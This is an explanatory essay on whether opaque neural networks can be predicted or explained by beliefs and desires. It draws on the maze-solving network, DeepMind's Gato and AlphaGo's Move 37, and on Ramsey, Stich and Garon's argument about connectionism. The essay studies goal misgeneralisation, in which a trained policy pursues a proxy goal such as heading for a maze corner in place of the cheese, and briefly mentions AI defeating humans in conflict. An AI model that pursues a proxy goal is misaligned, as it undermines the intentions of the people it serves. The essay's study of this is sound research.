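# Opaque neural networks: whether their behaviour can be predicted, and whether it can be explained by reasons

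## Background: trained networks and two kinds of explanation

People usually explain and predict each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs and wants. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted and no programmer chose. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers ask whether such a program has anything that works like a belief or a want, and how well anyone can predict its behaviour if it has neither. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini held that AI decisions are very difficult to predict when they cannot easily be explained by reasons.

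### A network that runs mazes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, passes them through a series of layers and outputs another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to each sum, for example by turning every negative sum into zero. The stored numbers, most of which are called weights, are the network's parameters, and they stay fixed after training. The numbers that pass between layers, called activations, change with every input.

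One small network will serve as an example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later examined the internal workings of one of them. That network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. At each step of the game, the network receives a picture of the maze, 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers in all. Its output gives a probability for each of five actions: up, right, down, left, or stay put. The game draws an action according to those probabilities, moves the mouse and sends the network the next picture.

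A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ means the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Here the policy is the trained network.

Nobody wrote the maze rule by hand. As Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, describes the division of labour, developers choose the general architecture, the learning algorithm and the environment to learn in, but they do not typically decide the values of the parameters. Those start out more or less random. Training then needs a number that measures how badly the network is doing, the loss. For a network that labels photographs, the loss is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter at once, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter rose slightly, and the training program shifts each parameter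 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Then it does the same again with new examples, a great many times.

Mazes come without a list of correct moves, so Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a reward to be made large does the work of a loss to be made small. The mouse earned +10 on reaching the cheese, and the maze ended there. The learning algorithm raised the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowered the probability of the others, over 200 million time steps in 100,000 computer-generated mazes. The usual quantity to maximise is the expected value of

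$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_{t}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, cheese at step 10 would be worth about 9.0 and cheese at step 50 about 6.1, so short routes score better. All that the procedure ever does is change 3.5 million numbers in whatever direction seems to raise this score. Whether the result contains anything like a wish for cheese is a further question, and the reward does not settle it.

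### When the mazes change

Mini and colleagues studied a network trained on mazes in which the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In the tests, it could be anywhere in the maze. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters afterwards. "Distribution" here means the probabilities with which different mazes appear. These probabilities change after training, so mazes that were rare or absent may become common.

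The shift matters because two rules earned much the same reward in training. When the cheese is in the top-right corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" lead to much the same moves. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this overlap precisely for any intended goal and any stand-in, or "proxy". They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A shift is dangerous when nearly all the training mazes are non-distinguishing and nearly all the later ones are not.

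When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese elsewhere, the policy still steered the mouse competently to the empty corner. They named this failure goal misgeneralisation. The network that Mini and colleagues examined was less consistent, going to the corner in some mazes, to the cheese in others, and to neither in a few.

### One action, two explanations

Saying that the mouse "wanted" the corner borrows from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting action by beliefs, desires and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives a simple example. John predicts that Betty, who is driving, will stop at a red light. He may reason that she wants to be safe, that she believes it is safest to stop at red lights, and that people, other things being equal, do what they believe will get them what they want. After Betty stops, the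 same belief and desire explain why she did.

A physiologist could explain the same stop without mentioning Betty's belief or desire. Light reached her retina, signals ran through her brain and down her spinal cord, muscles in her leg contracted and her foot pressed the pedal. Every step of that explanation may be correct, but it doesn't tell a passenger what the point of stopping was. The belief and the desire can't replace the physiological explanation either. If Betty's foot has become slow on the brake, knowing that she likes to be safe won't help her doctor find out why.

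The contrast is old. In Plato's *Phaedo* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, mocks the idea that he sits there because of how his bones and sinews bend. He grants that he could not do what he thinks proper without them, but says he is there because he judged it best to stay, a reason the physical explanation leaves out.

A reasons explanation gives what the agent saw in favour of the action. In the philosopher Donald Davidson's phrase, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the agent saw "something to be said for the action". An agent's reason may not justify the action. In an example from the same entry, a Chancellor taxes sugary drinks because the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is her reason but does not justify the tax. A causal explanation gives what brought the action about,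 whether or not anything counted in its favour. The two kinds of explanation can overlap, and Davidson thought that the reasons people act on are among the causes of what they do. But many causes, including mental ones, are not reasons. For example, someone who screams at a terrifying sight does so from fear, not for a reason.

Philosophers use the term "propositional attitudes" for beliefs, desires, intentions, suppositions, hopes and other stances towards a proposition, that is, towards something's being the case. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) regards them as central to how people understand one another, and probably to how they will understand AI systems. The kind of attitude matters as well as the proposition, since believing that an earthquake has occurred is very different from having one as a goal. Attitudes can also come in degrees,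 as when a person thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today. Most are inactive most of the time. For example, a person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. On Chalmers's account, if a network has attitudes, the active ones would be in its activations and the inactive ones in its weights, so researchers should look for them there.

### Opacity

Mini and colleagues had every parameter of the maze network on file, whereas nobody can list the strengths of all the connections in Betty's brain. The training method is also known, and *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often have to program it themselves. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes deep networks as fully transparent in a purely mathematical sense. But the formula for a trained network generally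 has no interpretation that lets a person understand how its parts contribute to the output.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it produces its outputs. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. As Zednik quotes it, a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes an element to be something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if the person could cite it to explain a later step or the final result. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when the person's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) applies this notion to deep networks. The impossibility is practical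 and depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can make some opaque systems less opaque.

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because they involve so many computations. At one multiplication a second, a person who used each of the maze network's parameters just once would need about forty days without sleep to work out a single move, and the convolutional layers use their parameters many times. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, who argue that humans cannot follow the computations in reasonable time, whether those of training or those that lead from an input to an output. This is true even if the training method is transparent, since a person can know the method and still be unable to follow 200 million steps of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add another difficulty in *Mechanistic Interpretability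 Needs Philosophy*, noting that single neurons and parameters often do not match any meaningful role. A person who finished the forty-day calculation might well not know which of the millions of products had to do with the cheese in the maze.

Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person, and different people need to know different things. Zednik's example is a program that scores the risk of lending to loan applicants. The bank teller needs to know what to type in and which number to pass on. The engineer who maintains the program needs to know what it does between input and output. A regulator needs to know whether the program breaks discrimination law. The applicant presumably wants to know why the bank said no.

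Chalmers broadly distinguishes two kinds of explanation by their audience. He uses "explainability" for explanation aimed at ordinary people, especially users and people affected by a system's decisions. For example, a doctor or patient might be told in plain terms why a system reached a diagnosis. "Interpretability", in his narrower sense, is explanation for theorists. It is often technical, and might cover how a language model learns from data or how it encodes a model of the world. Many writers use the two words interchangeably, so the word alone does not show which audience an author has in mind. The audience matters because a patient may get nothing from a correct diagram of a network's mechanism, even if it helps researchers a great deal.

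### Three meanings of "uninterpretable"

Someone who calls a network uninterpretable may mean that nobody can follow its computation, which is opacity. Or they may mean that nobody can state its reasons, either because the reasons are hidden or because the network has none, or that nobody can predict what it will do. These complaints often occur together and are easy to confuse, but each can be true without the others.

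Nobody can follow the computation in Betty's brain, for example, yet John can state her reasons and predict that she will stop. He can also predict this without considering her reasons, from the generalisation that most drivers stop at red lights. The philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that much everyday prediction works this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Mini and colleagues did something similar for the maze network. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time, without anyone having to follow the network's computation. It used the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the cheese to the square where the paths split, measured both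 in a straight line and in steps. Mini and colleagues read the result as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different conditions, but the statistical model predicts from distances alone, without referring to goals. It was also fitted to mazes where the cheese had already been moved, so it shows that the new behaviour had a pattern, but not that anyone could have predicted that pattern from the training mazes.

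Behaviour can also be explained without being predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. Engineers may be able to explain the failure afterwards, but the paper focuses on whether anyone could have anticipated it. Even if a person can follow a short program line by line, there may be no quicker way to find its output than to run it.

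The claim that "nobody can say what it will do" also needs to specify what cannot be predicted. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell when it is likely to fail. Two others show no simple pattern. A customer who asks a language model for a marketing speech may be glad not to know the wording in advance, as long as they can safely predict that it will contain nothing offensive. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) sets out to measure how well people feel they can predict a system, though they may be wrong about this.

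The dispute is about how these three conditions are related. Opacity alone cannot deprive a system of reasons or make it unpredictable, because human brains are opaque too; Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that people are fairly uninterpretable at the level of neurons. Anyone who thinks that networks are worse off than Betty therefore has to name something she has that they lack, and show that prediction depends on it, even though John seems able to predict using a rule about drivers.

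## The argument from opacity to unpredictability

According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Betty has beliefs and desires that explain what she does, and a trained network does not. They wrote their paper mainly to recommend a different kind of AI, one that keeps its goals and plans in plain English. They spend little more than a page on why ordinary networks are hard to interpret, so their argument needs to be spelled out more fully before anyone can test it.

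### Five steps

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not number their steps. The numbering here is a reconstruction:

1. Training does nothing but lower a loss.
2. The resulting policy has no folk-psychological structure, that is, no states that play the parts of beliefs, desires and plans.
3. So nobody can explain its actions by reasons.
4. People have no other explanation they can use, because single parameters match nothing in the world.
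5. What people cannot explain is hard for them to predict, above all in new situations.

If all five steps are true, trained policies are hard to predict. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more cautious in places, writing that AI behaviour is "often" not explainable by reasons and that it "can be hard" to say why a system did something. They also infer the difficulty of prediction directly from the lack of reasons. Step 4 supplies a missing premise, since an engineer who could trace an action to its causes might predict the next one without knowing any reasons. They argue for step 4 elsewhere on the page, noting that a single neuron may store unrelated information about dogs and cars.

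Step 2 is a stronger claim than it looks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain in a footnote that their arguments do not require the AI they favour to have genuine mental states, only to behave as though it had them. By the same standard, step 2 has to mean that a network contains nothing that even functions as a belief or a desire. They don't apply this standard consistently. A few pages earlier, they discuss a network that learned to collect shields in a game full of monsters and went on collecting them when the monsters were gone. They write that training had created "an intrinsic desire for shields". If they mean that literally, step 2 is false of this network, and even if they mean it figuratively, the description helps a reader predict what the network will do.

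They have a practical reason to care about step 3. The law relies on asking people to account for themselves: investigators detect hiring discrimination or police misuse of force partly by asking those involved what they did and why. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not think that a system becomes dangerous merely because nobody can get such an answer from it. Their point is that its overseers lose a familiar way of checking on it. (It isn't a perfect check on people either, since an employer who discriminates can give a false reason.)

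They also quote *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), in which Cappelen and Dever say they do not want people to be "imprisoned for reasons we can't understand". The quotation fits step 3 awkwardly, because reasons that nobody understands are still reasons. Cappelen and Dever also leave open whether networks have reasons at all. In their main example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output, 13,483, has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank tells her that the number means nothing by itself.

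Step 4 describes this situation. But Cappelen and Dever observe that a human brain is also a black box at that level, and that this has never prevented anyone from working out what people mean. Philosophers have explained meaning by a speaker's causal history or place in a community, among other things, and Cappelen and Dever are cautiously hopeful that similar accounts will work for networks. They treat the meaninglessness of a single neuron as a reason to look for meaning elsewhere.

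### Gato

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example of a system without reasons is Gato, a network from the AI company DeepMind. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes its training on 604 tasks, including playing video games, controlling simulated robots and a real robot arm, holding conversations and captioning photographs. Gato uses the same parameters, about 1.2 billion of them, for every task.

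Most of the training data came from other AI systems. For each simulated task, the team recorded a specialist agent trained on it by reinforcement learning and kept the episodes in which the agent scored at least 80% of its best sustained level. Records of games and robots made up about 85% of the training mix, and text and images made up the rest.

One network can handle all this because the team turned everything into a sequence of whole numbers, called tokens. Each word or piece of a word becomes one of 32,000 numbers. A button press becomes a number below 1,024, and a continuous quantity such as the force at a robot's joint is rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Pictures go in as small square patches. Gato takes in up to 1,024 tokens and outputs probabilities for the next one.

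In a video game, the network takes in the tokens for the current screen and outputs a token. A program outside the network converts that token into a button press, and the game returns a new screen. For the robot arm, the network produces several tokens in a row for each movement, twenty times a second. Text and button presses both use token numbers below 1,024, so the same output can be part of a word in a conversation or a button press in a game.

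Step 1 is plainly true of Gato. The loss for a sequence of tokens $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{l} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the token that actually came next, and $m_l$ is 1 if that token belongs to a text or a recorded action and 0 if it belongs to an image or another observation. A recorded action to which the network gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Gato never earned anything for winning a game. Its loss fell when it gave a higher probability to whatever the specialist had done.

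Gato became a competent imitator. It reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks and did as well as an average human or better on 23 Atari games. With the real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a network trained only to stack. Its conversation was often superficial or factually wrong.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that Gato "does not have anything like a folk psychology". Their reason is that it is an uninterpretable network that learned to solve problems by optimising a loss function. They cite no study of its internals. Reed and colleagues had briefly examined these by averaging the activations halfway through the network for episodes of 11 tasks and plotting the averages. Episodes of the same task clustered together, and a task held out of training landed beside a related one.

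These clusters show that large groups of activations can correspond to something a person can name, even if single parameters do not. But the clusters are still very different from beliefs. The tasks' inputs already differ, so a network could separate the tasks without representing what any of them is for.

Gato's prompt may be the closest thing it has to a desire. Operators tell Gato which task to perform by giving it part of a successful demonstration. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task. Half of those extracts came from the end of the episode, which Reed and colleagues call a form of goal conditioning. A picture of the finished stack therefore helps to determine what the arm does. That is something like having a goal, but the dial on a washing machine also determines what the machine does, and few people would say the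 machine has desires. To decide whether Gato is more like Betty or the washing machine, we would have to find out how the network uses the picture.

Gato is small and old by current standards, although *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes it as the policy trained on the most diverse set of such tasks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry more about its "sophisticated descendants", which might handle physical objects without first stating their plans in words. At least one later system of this general kind is built on a language model. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes how its developers adapted a multimodal language model, which takes in text and images, to move objects, navigate, play video games and operate computer interfaces. Evidence about beliefs in language models may therefore be more relevant to Gato's successors than to Gato.

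### Move 37

Their other example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround the most territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

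Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think moves like this raise two worries. One is the unpredictability that step 5 describes. The other is that AI systems that make decisions very differently from humans may use unfamiliar strategies to defeat humans in a conflict.

Move 37 is weak evidence for the first worry, partly because AlphaGo was more than a trained policy. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, one network proposed moves, another predicted the winner, and the program combined them with a search through possible continuations. The search, which people wrote, looked ahead along the promising lines and picked the move most likely to lead to a win. That is at least a crude version of choosing means to an end. Anyone can understand the purpose of the search, though nobody could have followed it in full. The British Go Association's report *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* gives Hassabis's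 figure of 10,000 positions a second, and AlphaGo took over a minute for each move in the first game, which makes more than 600,000 positions a move.

People also quickly found a rationale for the move. On the day of the game, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf explained in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) that two earlier stones, played at moves 15 and 29, made sense in light of it, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. His explanation shows the move's advantages, but it doesn't show that anything inside AlphaGo represented them, so it doesn't give AlphaGo's own reason for the move.

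Lee's attempts to predict AlphaGo had mixed results, judging by the summary of his memoir in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. He had studied its games from five months earlier and thought it no better than an amateur, but it had become much stronger by the time they met. He expected an aggressive opening to trouble it in the third game, but it didn't. In the fourth game he tried to provoke a calculation error and succeeded.

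An unfamiliar strategy is dangerous because it works and the other side is not ready for it, whether or not the strategist has reasons for it. A human general who had excellent reasons, and could state all of them, might still surprise an enemy with a plan that nobody had seen before.

### What training selects and what it builds

As stated, step 1 does not imply step 2, because the standard a process selects by does not settle what the process produces. Natural selection only favoured whatever left more descendants, yet it produced brains whose owners have beliefs. The fact that training only lowered a loss is therefore no better a reason to deny beliefs to a network than the fact that selection only favoured reproduction is to deny them to Betty.

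Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, make a related argument about language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text. They imagine two models, one trained to answer baseball questions and the other to give baking advice. Both work by next-token prediction, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the first can name who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but is very bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. The explanation has to mention what each model learned.

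They add that learning by reinforcement and evolving by natural selection have the same mathematical form. In a very simple learner, each possible response $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the learner picks it with probability $p_i = w_i / W$, where $W$ is the sum of all the weights. After picking response $i$, it adds the payoff $u_i$ to that weight. When $W$ is large, the expected change in $p_i$ on each trial is roughly

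$$\Delta p_i \approx \frac{p_i}{W}\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average payoff. Responses that pay better than average become more common. If $p_i$ is instead the share of a population with trait $i$, and $u_i$ is that trait's fitness, this is a standard equation of evolutionary theory. The payoffs appear in it and the machinery that produces the responses does not. A creature that acts on beliefs and one that acts on reflexes will spread equally fast if they do equally well.

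The parallel is looser for Gato than for this toy learner, because Gato learned from recorded answers rather than by trying out responses and receiving rewards. The same is true of the first stage of a language model's training, which Grzankowski and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning. But the objection to step 2 doesn't depend on the equation, only on the fact that a single standard of success can produce structures that are not part of that standard.

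Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that a product's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began to refine it as one. They argue that a language model is likewise more than a next-token predictor if its developers train it further to answer questions. This argument is less useful against step 2, since a thing can have the function of giving advice without having any beliefs, but it does show that "the loss" may refer to several different targets in succession.

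The training target also does not determine what the finished system can do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model connected to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

None of this establishes that networks have beliefs. Selection can also produce reflexes, and most living things survive without beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could make the weaker claim that Gato probably lacks beliefs, because nothing in its training required them and copying recorded actions looks like something a network could do without them. That is a reasonable guess about many of the 604 tasks, but a less certain one about Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that other AI researchers had proposed as a planning problem. There, keeping track of the boxes and looking ahead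 might well be the most efficient way to lower the loss.

### Explaining and predicting

Step 4 leaves out explanations that lie between a system's reasons and its individual parameters. Reed and colleagues give one themselves. They tested whether Gato's broad training helped a smaller version of the network learn four new tasks from limited demonstrations. It helped with some, but in an Atari boxing game a network that started from random parameters did better than any that had been trained beforehand. They suggest that the game's images looked too different from the rest of the data. This explanation mentions neither beliefs nor parameters. It may be wrong, but people can understand it and use it to predict trouble with other games that look unusual.

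*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) proposes studying language models in much the same way, using a system's training task, training examples and architecture to work out where it is likely to go wrong when people use it for other tasks. So even if a training target does not reveal a network's structure, it may help people predict what the network will do.

Step 5 treats explaining and predicting as if they stood or fell together. The match in Seoul provides a case of each without the other. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports what a different Go program, KataGo, would have done in the position before Move 37. It would have inserted one other exchange and then played exactly the same move. Somebody with KataGo on a laptop could therefore have come close to predicting the move that professionals took for a mistake, without having any reason for it and without understanding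 either program. (Nobody had KataGo's analysis in 2016, so this shows what is possible and not what anyone did.)

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game is the opposite case, since hardly anybody expected it but his beliefs and desires explain it well. Google gives it the same odds as Move 37, 1 in 10,000, and according to the British Go Association, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had assigned it a vanishingly small probability. Lee wanted to win and believed that the program would mishandle an awkward move. In an Agence France-Presse report carried by Courthouse News, he described his play as "tricky" and said that White 78 was not a move to counter straightforwardly.

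A spectator who had known Lee's reasons in advance might have predicted that he would try something awkward, but would have needed to be very good at Go to predict his exact move. Knowing a person's reasons often lets us predict the kind of thing they will do, but not the details. A spectator could predict AlphaGo about as well, by expecting some move that improved its chances of winning. Move 37 was probably surprising more because of AlphaGo's strength than because of any lack of reasons, since anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as the program.

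A better version of step 5 is that a system without beliefs and desires is no harder to predict in familiar situations, but people lose their best way to predict it in unfamiliar ones. Predictions from past behaviour work as long as the future resembles the past. Knowing what an agent believes and wants may still work when it doesn't, because the same desire can lead to different actions in different circumstances. John could predict that Betty would also stop for a fallen tree, even if he had never seen her meet one. This version is plausible and fits what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini most fear, but it is a claim about how well people predict, and they offer no measurements of that.

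They have a separate argument for the same conclusion, which the maze network illustrates. Training did not settle whether the mouse would head for the cheese or the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. This difficulty does not depend on whether the network has reasons, because even if it had a full set of beliefs and desires, its developers would not know which desire it had acquired.

### What would test each premise

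The published loss function is enough to check step 1 for Gato. For AlphaGo, it covers only the networks, because people wrote the search algorithm. Step 2 is a claim about what is inside a policy, so the most direct evidence would come from finding an internal state that carries information about the world, changing it, and seeing whether the policy's behaviour changes as a person's would if their belief changed.

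Behaviour can also provide evidence about step 2. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer can predict a language model's answers to new prompts from a single number, inferred from its other answers, that they interpret as its degree of belief. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, and that such predictions generally work better for more capable models. The result also bears on step 5, because the predictions are based on the inferred belief.

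*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, finds that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about what they believe. It also cites a 2024 paper by Goldstein and Levinstein to support the idea that a language model's internal model of the world could be a source of beliefs. So Goldstein's later work can be used to argue against step 2, at least for language models.

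Step 3 is mostly a philosophical matter. It follows from step 2 if a reasons explanation has to refer to states inside the agent that function as beliefs and desires, and some philosophers deny that it has to. To assess step 4, researchers would have to show whether units larger than a parameter, such as patterns of activation, can support explanations that a person can use. Testing step 5 requires an experiment on people in which one group learns a system's apparent beliefs and goals and another sees only a record of its past behaviour. Both groups would then forecast what the system does in situations unlike any in the record.

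## Whether a network can hold separate beliefs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give little argument for step 2, the claim that a trained policy contains nothing that works like a belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon made a more exact case for a similar claim in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), when connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, was changing cognitive science. They argued that networks of a certain kind have no part or state that could be a single belief, because each of their numbers helps to store many facts at once. They were writing about people, and concluded that if human memory works like such a network, people don't have beliefs either.

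### What a separate belief would be

Ramsey and colleagues start from the everyday view of beliefs and desires that people take for granted when they explain one another's behaviour. On this view, beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time, and one can be active while another is inactive. They are semantically interpretable, since each is a belief or desire that some particular thing is the case. They also help to cause behaviour and other beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues call these three claims propositional modularity.

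Their example of losing a single belief is Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This belief depends on others, since someone who knew nothing about cars or refrigerators couldn't have it. But a person who has those background beliefs can gain or lose this one on its own. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that this can't be strictly true, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. She accepts a rough form of the claim.

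A person can have two desires that are each reason enough for an action, yet act on only one of them. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and to talk to her research assistant, whom she expects to find there. Either desire would be enough to take her to the office, but people assume that there is still a fact about which one did. Perhaps she went only to see the assistant, although she would have gone for the e-mail if the assistant had been away.

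A person can hold two beliefs that each support the same conclusion, and may draw it from only one of them. For example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. When he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have inferred it from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

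These examples matter for step 3, the claim that nobody can explain a network's actions by reasons. Alice's reason for going to the office is whichever desire made her go. If a network had both desires in some form, but there was no fact about which one produced the output, nobody could give its reason, however good their instruments were.

### Two small networks

Many older models of memory have propositional modularity built in. In a "semantic network", a diagram of labelled points and links, every stored proposition has its own point. A researcher can delete the point for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a given search reached it.

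Ramsey and colleagues trained a neural network, Network A, to distinguish ten true statements about dogs, cats and fish from six false ones. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each statement as sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights and five biases, which are adjustable numbers that units add to their weighted sums.

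When the network is given "Dogs have fur", activity passes through the hidden units and produces a high output. Many weights and biases contribute to that output, but none is dedicated to a single statement, and many of the same ones contribute when the input is "Fish have gills". Ramsey and colleagues conclude that "it simply makes no sense to ask" whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped to cause an answer. Unlike Clouseau, who has separate beliefs about the hotel and the train, the network has no separate part for each proposition.

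Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new fact would be one more point with its links. Networks A and B differ in many places, and no set of those differences corresponds to the new fact. Some may have nothing to do with it, since two networks that start from different random numbers usually end up with different weights even after the same training. Training on a few more or a few fewer statements would give another set of weights. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues say the networks share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that could be the basis for a scientific law. Everyday psychology, by contrast, treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a class one can generalise about.

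The codes suggest a simpler reason why Network A has no separate record of each fact. Among the features in the sixteen statements, dogs and cats have those whose codes contain four or six 1s, and fish have those whose codes contain two. This rule gets all sixteen answers right, and two hidden units are enough to compute it. It also gives the two answers that Ramsey and colleagues report for statements outside the training set, yes to "Cats have legs" and no to "Cats have scales". They do not discuss whether the network learned the rule. If it did, it had no separate record that dogs have fur because it didn't need one, just as someone who can multiply doesn't need to memorise that 17 times 23 is 391. Facts that don't follow from a rule, such as which city a tower is in, are a better test of whether a network can hold separate beliefs.

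### A conditional claim

Ramsey and colleagues insist that their thesis is a conditional: if human memory is a network of the right sort, there are no beliefs. The network has to meet three conditions:

- It spreads what it stores widely over its weights and biases, so that nobody can isolate the part that represents a particular proposition.
- Its individual hidden units are not symbols. No unit, and no small group of units, stands in any straightforward way for a feature of the world.
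- It is a model of thinking itself, and not of the machinery that thinking runs on.

The condition about machinery deals with an obvious objection, that a network might only be the hardware on which separate beliefs run. Describing the network would then not rule out the beliefs, just as describing a computer's transistors does not rule out the documents stored on it. Ramsey and colleagues allow that some networks are like this. They restrict their claim to networks that researchers offer as rivals to the everyday account, as the theory that heat is molecular motion was a rival to the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Scientists who accepted molecular motion concluded that caloric did not exist.

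Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory meets the conditions, and thought it too early to tell. They expected some readers to argue instead that, since people obviously have beliefs, human memory can't be a network of this kind. Critics complained that tiny networks would not scale up, and that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such complaints bear on whether human memory is a network of this kind, not on whether people would lack beliefs if it were.

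Used to support step 2, the argument may rule out Betty's beliefs as well as Gato's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini want to say that Betty has beliefs and Gato does not, yet Egan presumes that no separate structures in the brain's wiring correspond to people's beliefs either. Anyone who uses the argument against Gato alone has to show that Betty's brain supports separate beliefs at some higher level of description and that Gato's network does not.

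### Where a belief might be

Several critics thought that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong part of the network. One suggestion was the pattern of activity in the hidden units. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produces the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which mark a point in a four-dimensional space, and every statement has its own point. The reply is that these patterns don't last as beliefs do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking of it until now. A pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network has only one at a time.

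A disposition does last. A sugar lump, for example, is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby. So perhaps the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a particular pattern of activation when it receives that statement. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions endure, but deny that each acts separately. While the network responds to one statement, it also has dispositions to respond to all the others, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that its disposition about the train contributed on this occasion and its disposition about the hotel did not.

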